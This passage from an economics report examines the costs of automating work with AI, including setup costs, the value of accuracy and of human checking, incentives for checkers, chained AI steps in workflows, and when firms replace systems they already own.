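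The losses are below normal turnover, but they are not small. If they came on top of the usual 11 per cent, the rate of loss in this kind of work would rise by more than half. Svanberg and colleagues expect some overlap, because AI will often replace work that other machines would have taken anyway. The comparison also leaves out the first phase, when tasks accounting for 23 per cent of the pay are already worth automating, and it assumes that costs fall steadily. If the cost of fitting AI to a firm dropped suddenly, many of the tasks in the second phase would become worth automating at the same time.

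### Paying by use

General-purpose models may have caused such a drop for some tasks. They are also a shared service, but a broader one than the examples Svanberg and colleagues gave, which were systems for a single purpose, such as classifying diamonds. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same model for thousands of tasks and charge by the token, so each customer pays towards the cost of training in proportion to use. A firm that already pays for a model to draft emails can try it on billing complaints right away.

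Suppose the billing firm could connect a rented model to its records for $5,000. Spread over five years at 10 per cent, that comes to about $1,300 a year. The firm with a $30,000 wage bill would have to save only 4.4 per cent of it to cover this cost, compared with 88 per cent for the $100,000 system. Renting usually costs more per unit of work, so suppose the rented model saves 10 cents a complaint and the firm's own system saves 20. Keeping the person is then cheapest if the desk has less than about one representative's work, renting is cheapest between one and twenty representatives, and building is cheapest above twenty.

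The $5,000 is the weak point in this example. Svanberg and colleagues also estimated the cost of a bare-bones system, with free data and computing, where the firm pays only for a small engineering team. A firm that rents a model but has to connect it to its own software is in roughly this position. The team costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year afterwards, or about $720,000 over five years in today's money. Even then, automation would save money only on tasks that account for 49 per cent of the wages paid for vision tasks. If connecting a rented model takes a team like that, token prices make little difference to a small firm.

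The fixed cost of automation depends on how closely the model must be integrated with a company's systems. A customer service representative can paste a complaint into a chatbot and edit the reply with almost no preparation. A system that issues refunds by itself needs access to payments, limits on what it may refund, and someone to repair the connection when the billing software changes.

The firm's own data can be just as big an obstacle. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photos of broken ones. A general-purpose model probably hasn't learned that company's catalog. The manufacturer could now send the catalog along with each photo instead of training a system on it, but someone would still have to assemble the catalog and keep updating it. Text is usually easier, because firms already have years of emails and support chats.

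David found a similar problem with reapers in Britain. According to Guinnane and Wright, British farmers had to drain and reshape their fields before they could use a reaper, and before 1875 the whole investment wouldn't have repaid a loan at 3.5 per cent. Neighbors could share a reaper, but each farmer still had to prepare their own fields.

Even so, Brookings probably overestimates how long the last mile will delay automation. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general-purpose models would replace specialized ones, partly because they expected progress to slow, but it has not slowed. They also expected engineering costs to fall less predictably than computing costs. But much of the engineering is writing and testing software, which AI agents now do well, so the cost of installing AI may fall along with the cost of running it.

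Physical work will probably benefit less. A baker can already photograph a bag of flour and ask a general-purpose model whether the flour has spoiled, for less than a cent and with nothing to install. But photographing the flour takes about as long as looking at it. To save the baker's time, the bakery would still need a fixed camera and a way to remove bad bags from the line.

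## Accuracy, checking and the last few per cent

A firm that installs an AI system still has to deal with the system's mistakes. How much a more accurate system saves the firm depends on whether someone checks the output.

### What one more point of accuracy is worth

Suppose a task takes a person one hour, and AI attempts it for almost nothing. Checking the attempt takes 0.25 hours. If the check finds a failure, a person spends an hour redoing the task. If nobody finds the failure, it costs the firm the equivalent of 10 hours of work, for instance in refunds and repairs. Suppose also, for now, that a check finds every failure. At a success rate of s, the average cost of a task in hours is

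0.25 + (1 − s) with checking, and 10(1 − s) without it

| Success rate | Cost with checking | Cost without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.65 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 97% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 98% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

With checking, raising accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the average time per task from 0.65 to 0.35 hours. Each percentage point saves 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds. The check takes 0.25 hours however accurate the AI is, so the total can't fall below that.

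Above a success rate of about 97.2 per cent, dropping the check saves time overall. Each further point saves 0.1 hours, or six minutes, ten times as much as a point below that rate. The last 2.8 points together save 0.28 hours, almost as much as the 30 points between 60 and 90 per cent.

At exactly 97.2 per cent accuracy, it costs the firm the same to have a person check the AI's work as to leave it unchecked. Checking uses about 17 minutes of human work per task, whereas without it people only have to clean up after failures. An improvement in accuracy that saves the firm almost nothing can therefore eliminate most of the remaining human work.

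The threshold depends mostly on how much time a mistake wastes. If an uncaught failure wastes L hours and a check takes v hours, dropping the check saves time when the failure rate is below v/(L − 1). With a 15-minute check, the AI must succeed more than 75 per cent of the time if a failure wastes two hours, and more than about 99.7 per cent if it wastes a hundred. Faster checking also raises the threshold. A three-minute check would be worth keeping until the AI succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time.

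A firm also has to know its success rate. If it checks 1,000 outputs and finds 25 failures, its best estimate is 97.5 per cent, give or take about a point. That isn't precise enough to tell whether checking is still worthwhile, so a cautious firm might continue for a while after it no longer is.

### How well people catch errors

People don't catch every failure. If the checker in the example catches only half, the average time with checking becomes 0.25 + 5.5(1 − s) hours, because half the failures take up one hour and the other half take up ten. AI with checking then has to succeed more than 86.4 per cent of the time to use fewer hours than a person, compared with 25 per cent when the checker catches everything. Skipping the check saves time once AI succeeds more than 94.4 per cent of the time, instead of 97.2. Bad checking therefore narrows, from both ends, the range of success rates in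 which partial automation (AI does part of the task, and a person does or checks the rest) takes the least time.

The assumption that checkers catch half the errors is not too pessimistic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers, and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The AI product was simulated, and users might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

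Checking works much better in some other settings. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A clinician who was present for the conversation knows roughly what the note should say, and a misheard word often looks wrong on the page. Omissions are harder to spot because they leave nothing to notice. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

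Much of what language models produce can't be checked by that kind of easy comparison. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, point out that only someone with subject expertise can tell the models' errors from correct output. Without that expertise, or the time to use it, people rely on shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several that researchers have observed, such as taking a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers sometimes assume that code is correct because it passes its automated tests.

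Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the targets when only one item in ten was a target. Combining several people's judgments usually reduces misses, but it didn't help there because most people missed the same targets. At a 97 per cent success rate, failures would be even rarer than those targets, at three in a hundred.

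Better displays help with some of this. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways for an AI assistant to help people check facts in cases where the AI had low confidence in its judgment. Showing people only the evidence the AI found raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right, and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Other displays helped when the AI was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing the work of AI agents. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. In the example, this interface would lower the 0.25 hours without changing the share of failures caught.

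### Who pays attention to a check that rarely finds anything

Suppose a careful check takes effort that the checker values at $10, and the firm pays a bonus for each correct output. The check makes a difference only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, the bonus has to be at least $100 to make checking worthwhile, and if it is wrong one time in a hundred, at least $1,000. In the second case, the firm pays the $1,000 on nearly every task, because nearly every output is correct.

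*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the output, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. More elaborate bonus schemes may slow this growth but can't stop it. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, says that a firm in this position may sensibly delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

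Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. If the firm puts a known mistake into 5 per cent of tasks and pays $200 for each one caught, a careful checker earns an average of $10 a task however good the AI is. Planting also makes errors less rare, which might reduce the misses described above, provided the planted errors look like the AI's real mistakes.

I don't expect most offices to need $1,000 bonuses. The model leaves out managers who can see whether someone opened the file, and people who check carefully because they take pride in their work.

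 Their pay also rarely depends on accuracy alone.

The person who decides whether to check AI's work often doesn't bear all the consequences of a mistake. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. In the model, the worker's best choice switches abruptly between the three, and a better AI system can leave the employer worse off.

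In the running example, suppose the firm loses 10 hours to an uncaught failure but the employee loses only two. The employee gains by skipping the check once the AI succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time, while the firm benefits from checks until the success rate reaches 97.2 per cent. If a new model raises the success rate from 74 to 76 per cent, the employee stops checking, and the firm's average loss rises from 0.51 to 2.4 hours a task.

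People seem to check less as they automate more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed code changes in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no detected AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with AI use, and below 30 per cent for the heaviest automators. But only about half of that last group's changes were reviewed even in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI explains only part of the gap.

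Less checking may not do much damage if the output is good. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its staff to double their output. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more work overall rather than repairs to AI's mistakes. This evidence is weak because the study couldn't link each fix to the change that caused the bug.

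Firms can also use AI to check AI, though the checker can miss errors. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers and found that Anthropic's small Haiku model, at its high-effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, including 16 whose defects it had described in its reviews. Even a mediocre AI check can be valuable if it costs almost nothing. If a system succeeds 94.4 per cent of the time and the check catches half its failures, undetected failures fall from 5.6 to 2.8 per cent of cases, which is low enough in the example to drop the human check.

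### How much accuracy a firm should buy

This report has so far treated the AI's accuracy as fixed. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, which Wensu Li and colleagues published in March 2026, treats accuracy as something a firm can buy and works out how much is worth buying. It builds on data from Svanberg and colleagues and, like their study, covers computer vision.

The first step is to find out what accuracy costs. Li and colleagues took a vision model that had already learned from general images and trained it further on specific tasks, in 80 different settings. They varied the number of categories the model had to tell apart (from 2 to 500), the number of training images, the size of the model and the length of training. They measured performance by cross-entropy loss, a score that falls as the model puts more probability on the right answer. The loss followed a scaling law, in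 which it is proportional to

α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G

where D is the number of images, T the number of training steps, M the size of the model, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Each of the first three terms shrinks as its input grows, but by less and less. For a task with two categories, b is 0.40, so doubling the training steps cuts the second term by about 24 per cent, and the next 24 per cent takes another doubling.

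The second step turns accuracy into labor saved. Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks at the image. It is 0.69 for two equally likely answers and 6.2 for 500. A worker who looks at the image removes most of that uncertainty, but not all, since workers make mistakes too. Li and colleagues assume that the time a worker needs is proportional to the uncertainty the worker has to remove, citing psychology experiments in which people take longer to choose when there is more uncertainty. The share of labor that AI saves is then

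(H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_worker)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, and H_AI and H_worker are what remains after the AI or the worker has finished. If a two-answer task starts at 0.69, the AI leaves 0.20 and a worker would leave 0.10, the AI saves 0.49/0.59, or 83 per cent of the labor. When the AI does as well as the worker, it saves all of it.

The two steps together show how quickly returns diminish. On a two-category task, a small system saves 80 per cent of the labor. Using four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times larger raises the saving to 91 per cent. The extra images alone would cost about $460,000 at the study's default price. On a task with 500 categories, the same expansion raises the saving from 35 to 75 per cent, so extra accuracy is worth more where the task is hard and the AI is still poor at it.

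To apply this to real jobs, Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people who said they were familiar with the occupations, asking for workers' typical error rate and the error rate of someone guessing blindfolded. Each task got about ten answers on average. A language model, GPT-4o, estimated how many subtasks and categories each task involves, and researchers reviewed its estimates. Inspecting a light truck, for example, involves about 20 subtasks, most of them simple questions such as whether the oil level is adequate.

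The firm then chooses the accuracy that minimizes the cost of the AI plus the labor still needed, which leads to one of three outcomes:

- No automation, if the labor saved can't cover the fixed cost of about $3.5 million per system.
- Partial automation, if the system pays for itself but the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labor it saves.
- Full automation, if it is worth paying for accuracy until the AI matches the worker.

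For firms that build their own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8 per cent of vision tasks, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99 per cent of firms automate nothing, because most firms are small. If one system served the whole economy, the total would rise to 99.6 per cent, of which 95.8 points would be full automation. Even then, the automated work would account for less than 4 per cent of all US pay, since most work isn't visual.

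### Whether partial automation lasts

Li and colleagues find that partial automation makes up 78 per cent of the automated work when each firm builds its own system, but only 4 per cent when the whole economy shares one. These results cast doubt on their conclusion that partial automation is "often the long-run cost-minimizing outcome" and not just a stage on the way to full automation.

A system's accuracy costs the same to develop however many people use the system. Suppose it costs $5 million to go from saving 90 per cent of the labor on a task to saving all of it. A firm that spends $1 million on that labor over the life of the system would gain only $100,000, so it should stop at 90 per cent. An industry that spends $1 billion over the same period would gain $100 million, so it should pay for the improvement.

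When firms share a general-purpose model across many tasks, the next gain in accuracy reaches every user at once with the next model, so no customer has to decide whether it is worth developing. Li and colleagues left very large models out of their analysis, partly because these would "trivially achieve full automation" on reasonably simple tasks. That is understandable in a study of specialized vision systems, but it excludes what is now the most important case.

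In the study, AI does only part of zoologists' species identification, because training it to tell about 260 categories apart is expensive. But a general-purpose model can learn species from public photographs, at no cost to the zoologists' employers.

The formula for labor saved may also overstate the savings from partial automation, because it assumes that a person can pick up where the AI left off. That works if the AI narrows a scan down to three possible diagnoses and the radiologist chooses between them. If the AI instead gives one confident answer that might be wrong, the radiologist may have to read the whole scan again. Similarly, errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies to patients can leave doctors with more editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

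Partial automation can also erode the skills it depends on. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns from handling the AI's failures and loses skill when the AI does the work. To keep their skill constant, the worker must personally handle a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, that share is half when the AI fails one time in ten, and 91 per cent when it fails one time in a hundred. At the lower failure rate, AI therefore saves very little labor unless the firm lets the worker's skill decline, which makes the worker's checks less useful.

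Some partial automation should still last. A general-purpose model lacks information about a firm's unwritten exceptions, and a new release won't supply it. Many tasks include physical work that the software can't do. And a human check can be worth its cost where a mistake is very expensive, even when the AI is almost always right.

But having a person check every output seems temporary for most ordinary work. A more durable arrangement is to check only the cases where a mistake would be serious. In the one-hour example with a perfect checker, a firm whose AI succeeds 95 per cent of the time should check only the cases where a failure would cause a loss equal to more than 6 hours of work. The cutoff rises to 11 hours at 97.5 per cent and 26 hours at 99 per cent. With each small improvement, the firm can stop checking a few more cases, so checking declines gradually unless many cases carry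 about the same risk.

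## Work whose steps depend on one another

So far we have treated settling a billing complaint as one task. In practice, a representative has to find the right account, work out what went wrong, decide on a refund and write to the customer. If the representative opens the wrong account, the complaint won't be settled correctly, however carefully they do the other steps.

Economists call work of this kind O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, multiplying the qualities of the steps gives the quality of the whole job. A job with ten steps goes right about 90 per cent of the time if each step goes right 99 per cent of the time, but only about 35 per cent of the time if each step goes right 90 per cent of the time.

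Because the qualities multiply, the value of improving one step depends on the quality of all the others. Suppose better AI raises the success rate of one step in a ten-step job from 90 to 100 per cent. The success rate of the whole job rises by about 4 percentage points if the other nine steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, and by about 9 points if they each succeed 99 per cent of the time. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes David Autor's conclusion that automating some steps of a process makes the remaining human steps more valuable.

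### Where the freed time goes

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the algebra. Suppose the worker splits the day evenly among n tasks and does each with a quality of 1. If machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, output changes by a factor of

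θ^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k)

If a machine takes over one of ten tasks, the second part of the formula is (10/9)^9, or about 2.58, so output rises as long as the machine does its task at least 39 per cent as well as the worker did. If machines take over nine of the ten tasks, each must do its task at least 77 per cent as well. A machine can be clearly worse than the worker it replaces and still raise output, though the firm also has to pay for the machine.

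These figures are too generous, because they come from a model in which doubling the time spent on a task doubles the quality. A representative with ten extra minutes to decide on a refund would probably make much the same decision.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt machines in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly. Suppose a worker has three tasks, the output is worth $100 a day, and a machine for any one task rents for $250 a day. The table shows what is left after paying the rent.

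| Machine quality (worker = 1 at the start) | No machines | One machine | Two machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | $100 | $65 | $88 |
| 1.45 | $100 | $76 | $131 |

An improvement of less than 4 per cent in the machines' quality is enough to move the firm from using no machines to using two. Using only one machine loses money both before and after the improvement, so a firm that tried one first might decide that the technology wasn't ready. Two machines work better together because their qualities multiply and the worker can spend the whole day on the remaining task.

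Pay can rise for the same reason. The worker's remaining task now multiplies the output of two good machines, so an hour of the worker's time is worth more. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can put more care into strategy. He warns that the effect on pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative. Even if pay rises, the firm may need fewer lawyers unless clients buy much more legal work.

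In the model, a worker who once had ten tasks and now has one does it ten times as well, so a machine would have to be ten times as good as the worker originally was just to keep output the same. But automating that last task saves the worker's entire wage. aleximas argues that firms will therefore invest far more to automate the only task left in a job than to automate one task of twenty. A commenter on aleximas's essay concluded that such jobs would become more and more valuable until they suddenly disappeared.

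All of this is theory. To test it, researchers would need to know how workers spend their freed time and whether the rest of their work gets better. Gans lists both among the data researchers should start collecting.

Learning can also link tasks. In *Workflows and Automation*, Philip Trammell observes that doing one task often makes a person better at related ones. Workers therefore continue to do some tasks that AI could do, and automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more, because workers no longer need the practice. AI systems can learn across tasks too. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that automation can spread from task to task when data from one task improves AI at another, or when the two tasks need the same basic skills.

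### AI chains

The tasks in Gans and Goldfarb's model have no particular order. When work does have an order, AI can pass its output from one step straight to the next, which saves checking. Mert Demirer and colleagues analyze this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a firm can have each step done in one of three ways:

- Manual: a person does the step without AI.
- Augmented: AI does the step, and a person writes the prompt and checks the output.
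- Automated: AI does the step and passes the output to another AI step without anyone checking it.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. The data scientist could define the question, ask AI for a report, check the report and present it. AI would then find the data, analyze it and draft the report without anyone checking the intermediate results. These three steps form an AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output.

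If the check fails, the AI starts the chain again. The expected human time is therefore

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the success rate of one step. Suppose each check takes 4 minutes. With a success rate of 90 per cent, three steps take 13.3 minutes if a person checks each one and 5.5 minutes as a chain. With a success rate of 50 per cent, they take 24 minutes separately and 32 as a chain. Chaining therefore saves time only if AI is fairly reliable at every step.

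The model includes only human time and leaves out the cost of running the AI. This simplification is reasonable where computing costs far less than a worker's time.

### A two-step example

Demirer and colleagues show what happens as AI improves with a job that has two steps. The first takes 6 minutes by hand, and checking AI's attempt at it takes 3.5 minutes. The second takes 8 minutes by hand and 4 to check. AI quality, a, runs from 0 to 1. AI succeeds at the first step with probability a^11 and at the second with probability a, so the first step is much harder for it. The firm has three arrangements worth considering:

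- A person does both steps, which takes 14 minutes.
- A person does the hard step and AI does the easy one, which takes 6 + 4/a minutes.
- AI does both steps as a chain, which takes 4/a^12 minutes.

The firm could also have someone check AI's work on the hard step separately, but that is never the cheapest option in this example.

| AI quality, a | AI's success rate on the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Human time (minutes) |
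|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | under 0.1% | No AI | 14.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.4% | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.90 | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.92 | 40% | AI does the easy step | 10.3 |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI does both | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 90% | AI does both | 4.5 |

The arrangement that takes the least time changes when AI quality reaches 0.5 and about 0.92, which Demirer and colleagues call reorganization thresholds. Below 0.5, better AI saves no time because the firm doesn't use it. Raising quality from 0.6 to 0.9 saves 2.2 minutes, while raising it from 0.92 to 0.99 saves 5.8 minutes, even though the improvement is less than a quarter as large.

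The effect of a small improvement therefore depends on how good AI already is. A 5 per cent rise in quality reduces human time by about 2 per cent if quality starts at 0.85, but by 44 per cent if it starts at 0.93.

At the upper threshold, the firm saves no time by switching, since both arrangements take 10.3 minutes. But a person who spent 6 of those minutes doing the hard step by hand now spends all 10.3 prompting the AI and checking its output, which is wrong about 60 per cent of the time.

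AI's success rate on the hard step rises from almost zero to 42 per cent before AI does any of that work. If the step stood alone, a person would keep doing it until AI's success rate reached 58 per cent. AI takes over the step earlier when it is part of a chain because nobody has to check it separately. How good AI must be at a task therefore depends on the steps before and after it, and AI may end up doing work that a person would do more cheaply if the task stood alone.

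An extreme case has three steps. The first takes 25 minutes by hand and 25 to check, and AI gets it right 95 per cent of the time. The second takes 6 minutes by hand, and AI gets it right only 30 per cent of the time. The third takes 8 minutes by hand and 4 to check, and AI gets it right 90 per cent of the time. If the firm assigned each step separately to whichever was faster, a person or AI, a person would do the first two and the total would be 35.4 minutes. Giving all three to AI takes 15.6 minutes. The middle step goes to AI, even though AI usually fails at it, because it connects two steps that AI does well.

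Demirer and colleagues compare this pattern with the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues described in 2021. Technologies such as electricity and the computer added little to productivity, and sometimes seemed to lower it, until firms had reorganized production around them. The comparison fits only part of the J, because better AI never raises costs in the chain model, so productivity doesn't dip. A dip can occur when firms spend time and money reorganizing before they benefit, but the model lets them rearrange their work for free. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) notes that organizations have historically had to change to adopt new technologies. On whether AI requires the same, he writes, "We know almost nothing about this so far".

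### Why the order of steps matters

Suppose a job has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and AI succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds 30 per cent of the time. An easy step checked on its own would take 8.6 minutes with AI, slightly longer than by hand.

If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are consecutive, AI can do both as a chain in 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the job takes 24.2 minutes. The steps and the AI are the same in both cases, so a measure of exposure that counted the steps AI does well would give both jobs the same score.

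To capture this difference, Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index, which is higher when the steps that AI does well are scattered. The index is the expected cost of a simple plan made by someone who knows in advance which steps AI will get right on its first attempt. That person puts each unbroken run of successes into one chain and handles every other step separately. If every check takes one unit of time and no step takes less than that by hand, the order of the steps affects the index only through

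q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₙ₋₁qₙ

The index falls as the sum of the products of neighboring steps' success rates rises. With success rates of 90, 10, 90 and 10 per cent, the sum is 0.27. Putting the two 90 per cent steps first raises it to 0.91, which lowers the index by 0.64 units of checking time. The index is only a rough guide to the cost of the best arrangement. Demirer and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, it lies between 0.25 and 1.25 times that cost.

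### Three tests

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model on two datasets. The larger covers 872 occupations in O\*NET. For each task, they had human ratings of whether AI could do it and records of whether people used Claude for it. O\*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so they asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

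The other set comes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members have written down the steps of common business processes in the order people perform them. The set has 13,482 steps in 525 groups. To find out which of these steps AI does, Demirer and colleagues matched them to similar O\*NET tasks. Only 15 per cent had a close enough match, and the researchers counted the rest as steps that AI could not do and did not do.

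Demirer and colleagues first tested whether steps done by AI occur next to each other. In O\*NET, runs of such steps averaged 1.45 steps, longer than in any of 1,000 random reorderings. In the business processes, the average was 1.16, compared with 1.09 in random order. Both results support the prediction, but most runs were only one step long. The O\*NET result also weakened when they kept only the tasks that workers do often. Under eight of the twelve definitions of "often" they tried, the average was within the normal range for random orderings.

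The next test compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or just after. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points when the comparison accounted for the type of occupation or activity, which is still sizable because people used AI for only 13 per cent of all the tasks. In these stricter comparisons, using AI for a task two places away made little or no difference. The business processes had too few suitable steps for this test.

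The final test was whether scattered steps hold back the use of AI. They did among the business processes, where a rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done by AI. There was no clear relationship in O\*NET. Demirer and colleagues argue that the effect is visible only where the order of steps is accurately recorded, which is plausible. But the size of the effect also varied a lot, from 0.11 to 0.63 standard deviations, depending on how close a match they required.

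The O\*NET results rely on GPT-5-mini to order the tasks, and it might put similar tasks side by side. People probably use AI for similar tasks anyway, so this would produce clusters even without chaining. To check the model's ordering, Demirer and colleagues shuffled the steps of 345 of the documented processes and asked it to restore their order. It put 70 per cent of neighboring pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and restored 24 per cent of the processes exactly. They also tested it on records of what organizations had done in 215,715 cases. It ordered 79 per cent of all pairs correctly, ranging from 96 per cent for traffic fines to 49 per cent for domestic travel claims, which is no better than guessing.

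The model therefore recovers much of the real order, but real workflows also tend to group similar activities, so AI use could cluster even in a perfectly recorded sequence. The Claude data show which tasks people used AI for, but not whether AI passed work from one task to the next without a check. They also date from 2025, before agents accounted for most AI use, so newer data might show much longer chains.

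### When failures repeat and steps change

The chain model assumes that failures are independent in two ways. A failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely, and every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt.

Failures at different steps probably often occur in the same cases. A customer's confusing email might cause AI to misread the complaint, choose the wrong refund and write the wrong reply. This overlap makes a chain of steps more reliable than multiplying their success rates implies. If ten steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds 60 per cent of the time when failures are independent and 95 per cent of the time when they all occur in the same cases. Agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes, for instance by running the code they have just written.

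Retries probably help less than they do in the model. If AI fails because it lacks information, it will usually fail again. If a second attempt never helped in the two-step example, a person would have to do the work by hand after one failed check. The upper threshold would then rise from about 0.92 to 0.95, and AI would have to succeed at the hard step 57 per cent of the time instead of 42.

The assumption that worries me most is that a check of the last output reveals every earlier mistake.

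In the three-step example, checking the first step takes 25 minutes, yet the firm relies on a 4-minute check at the end to catch any error in that step. A data scientist who reads a polished report may not notice that AI used the wrong year's figures. Long chains are safer when checking the final result also checks all the earlier steps, as with a program that either runs correctly or doesn't.

The model also assumes a fixed list of steps, although AI may make some of them unnecessary. For example, if one system handles a complaint from start to finish, nobody has to write a summary for the next department. A firm that removes such steps could gain from AI sooner than the model predicts.

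Demirer and colleagues let firms redraw the boundaries between jobs in the long run. A worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, and each job costs the firm its total skill multiplied by its total time. A broad job therefore means paying for skills that go unused much of the time. Narrow jobs avoid this, but workers must hand work over to each other, which takes time.

In their example, three tasks need skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing the work to someone else takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. Using three specialists costs 18.5, while giving the first two tasks to one person costs 18, so the firm combines them. If AI takes over the first task and leaves an hour of checking that needs a skill of only 1, three specialists cost 10.5 and combining the first two tasks costs 11, so the firm splits the job again. With other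 numbers, AI would make jobs broader, and the model doesn't predict which outcome will be more common.

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that smooth technological progress usually changes the content of jobs gradually, and that firms save little by adjusting the boundaries between jobs. Abrupt reorganization happens when the number of separate jobs changes, or when standard interfaces make work easier to hand over. He also finds that AI can lead firms to regroup tasks without automating any of them, by reducing how much context people lose when work changes hands.

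## Replacing a system that already works

A firm considering AI has usually already spent money on its existing method, such as on software and staff training. It can't get that money back, which can be a good reason to keep the existing method even when a better one is available.

### Equipment the firm has already paid for

Suppose the billing firm bought an early AI system two years ago that costs $40,000 a year to run. A new one would do the same work for $20,000 a year. Setting it up would cost $100,000, or $26,400 a year over five years at 10 per cent interest, so its full cost would be $46,400 a year. The firm should keep the old system, even though the new one would cost half as much to run.

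If the old system also costs $100,000 to set up, its full cost to a competitor starting from nothing is $66,400 a year, so the competitor should buy the new one. The two firms could use different technology for years without either making a mistake.

The economist W. E. G. Salter set out this rule for industrial plant around 1960. A firm should scrap equipment it owns only when running it costs more than the full cost of the new method, including setup. In the example, the firm should switch only if the new system's running cost falls below $13,600 a year, about a third of the old system's. *Replacement Analysis*, a set of course notes, adds that keeping a machine for another year also costs the firm the resale value the machine loses that year. That matters for a truck, but a custom software system usually has no resale value to lose.

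Salter's rule favors keeping old machines more than it favors keeping workers, because most of the cost of a worker is a wage the firm pays every month. But some of the cost is sunk. Pindyck (1990) notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that hiring, training and firing are expensive, so a firm can't fully reverse a decision to hire someone. When a representative resigns, the firm has to pay to recruit and train a replacement. AI therefore needs a smaller advantage to replace someone who is leaving than someone who is staying.

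Workers' skills can also be a reason to keep the old method. *Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of economic theory, mentions a 1991 model by Chari and Hopenhayn in which each technology requires its own skills, so people who are good at the old technology gain less from switching.

An old method can persist because it has a real advantage, which is easily mistaken for inertia. Leunig (2001), in *New answers to old questions*, found that demand was the main reason Lancashire cotton mills kept using an old spinning machine, the mule, long after the newer ring was available. Lancashire made far more fine yarn than other countries, and mules spun it better. The cost of fitting rings in with the mills' other machines also slowed adoption, but it mattered less. Some historians had instead blamed conservative owners.

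### When it pays to wait

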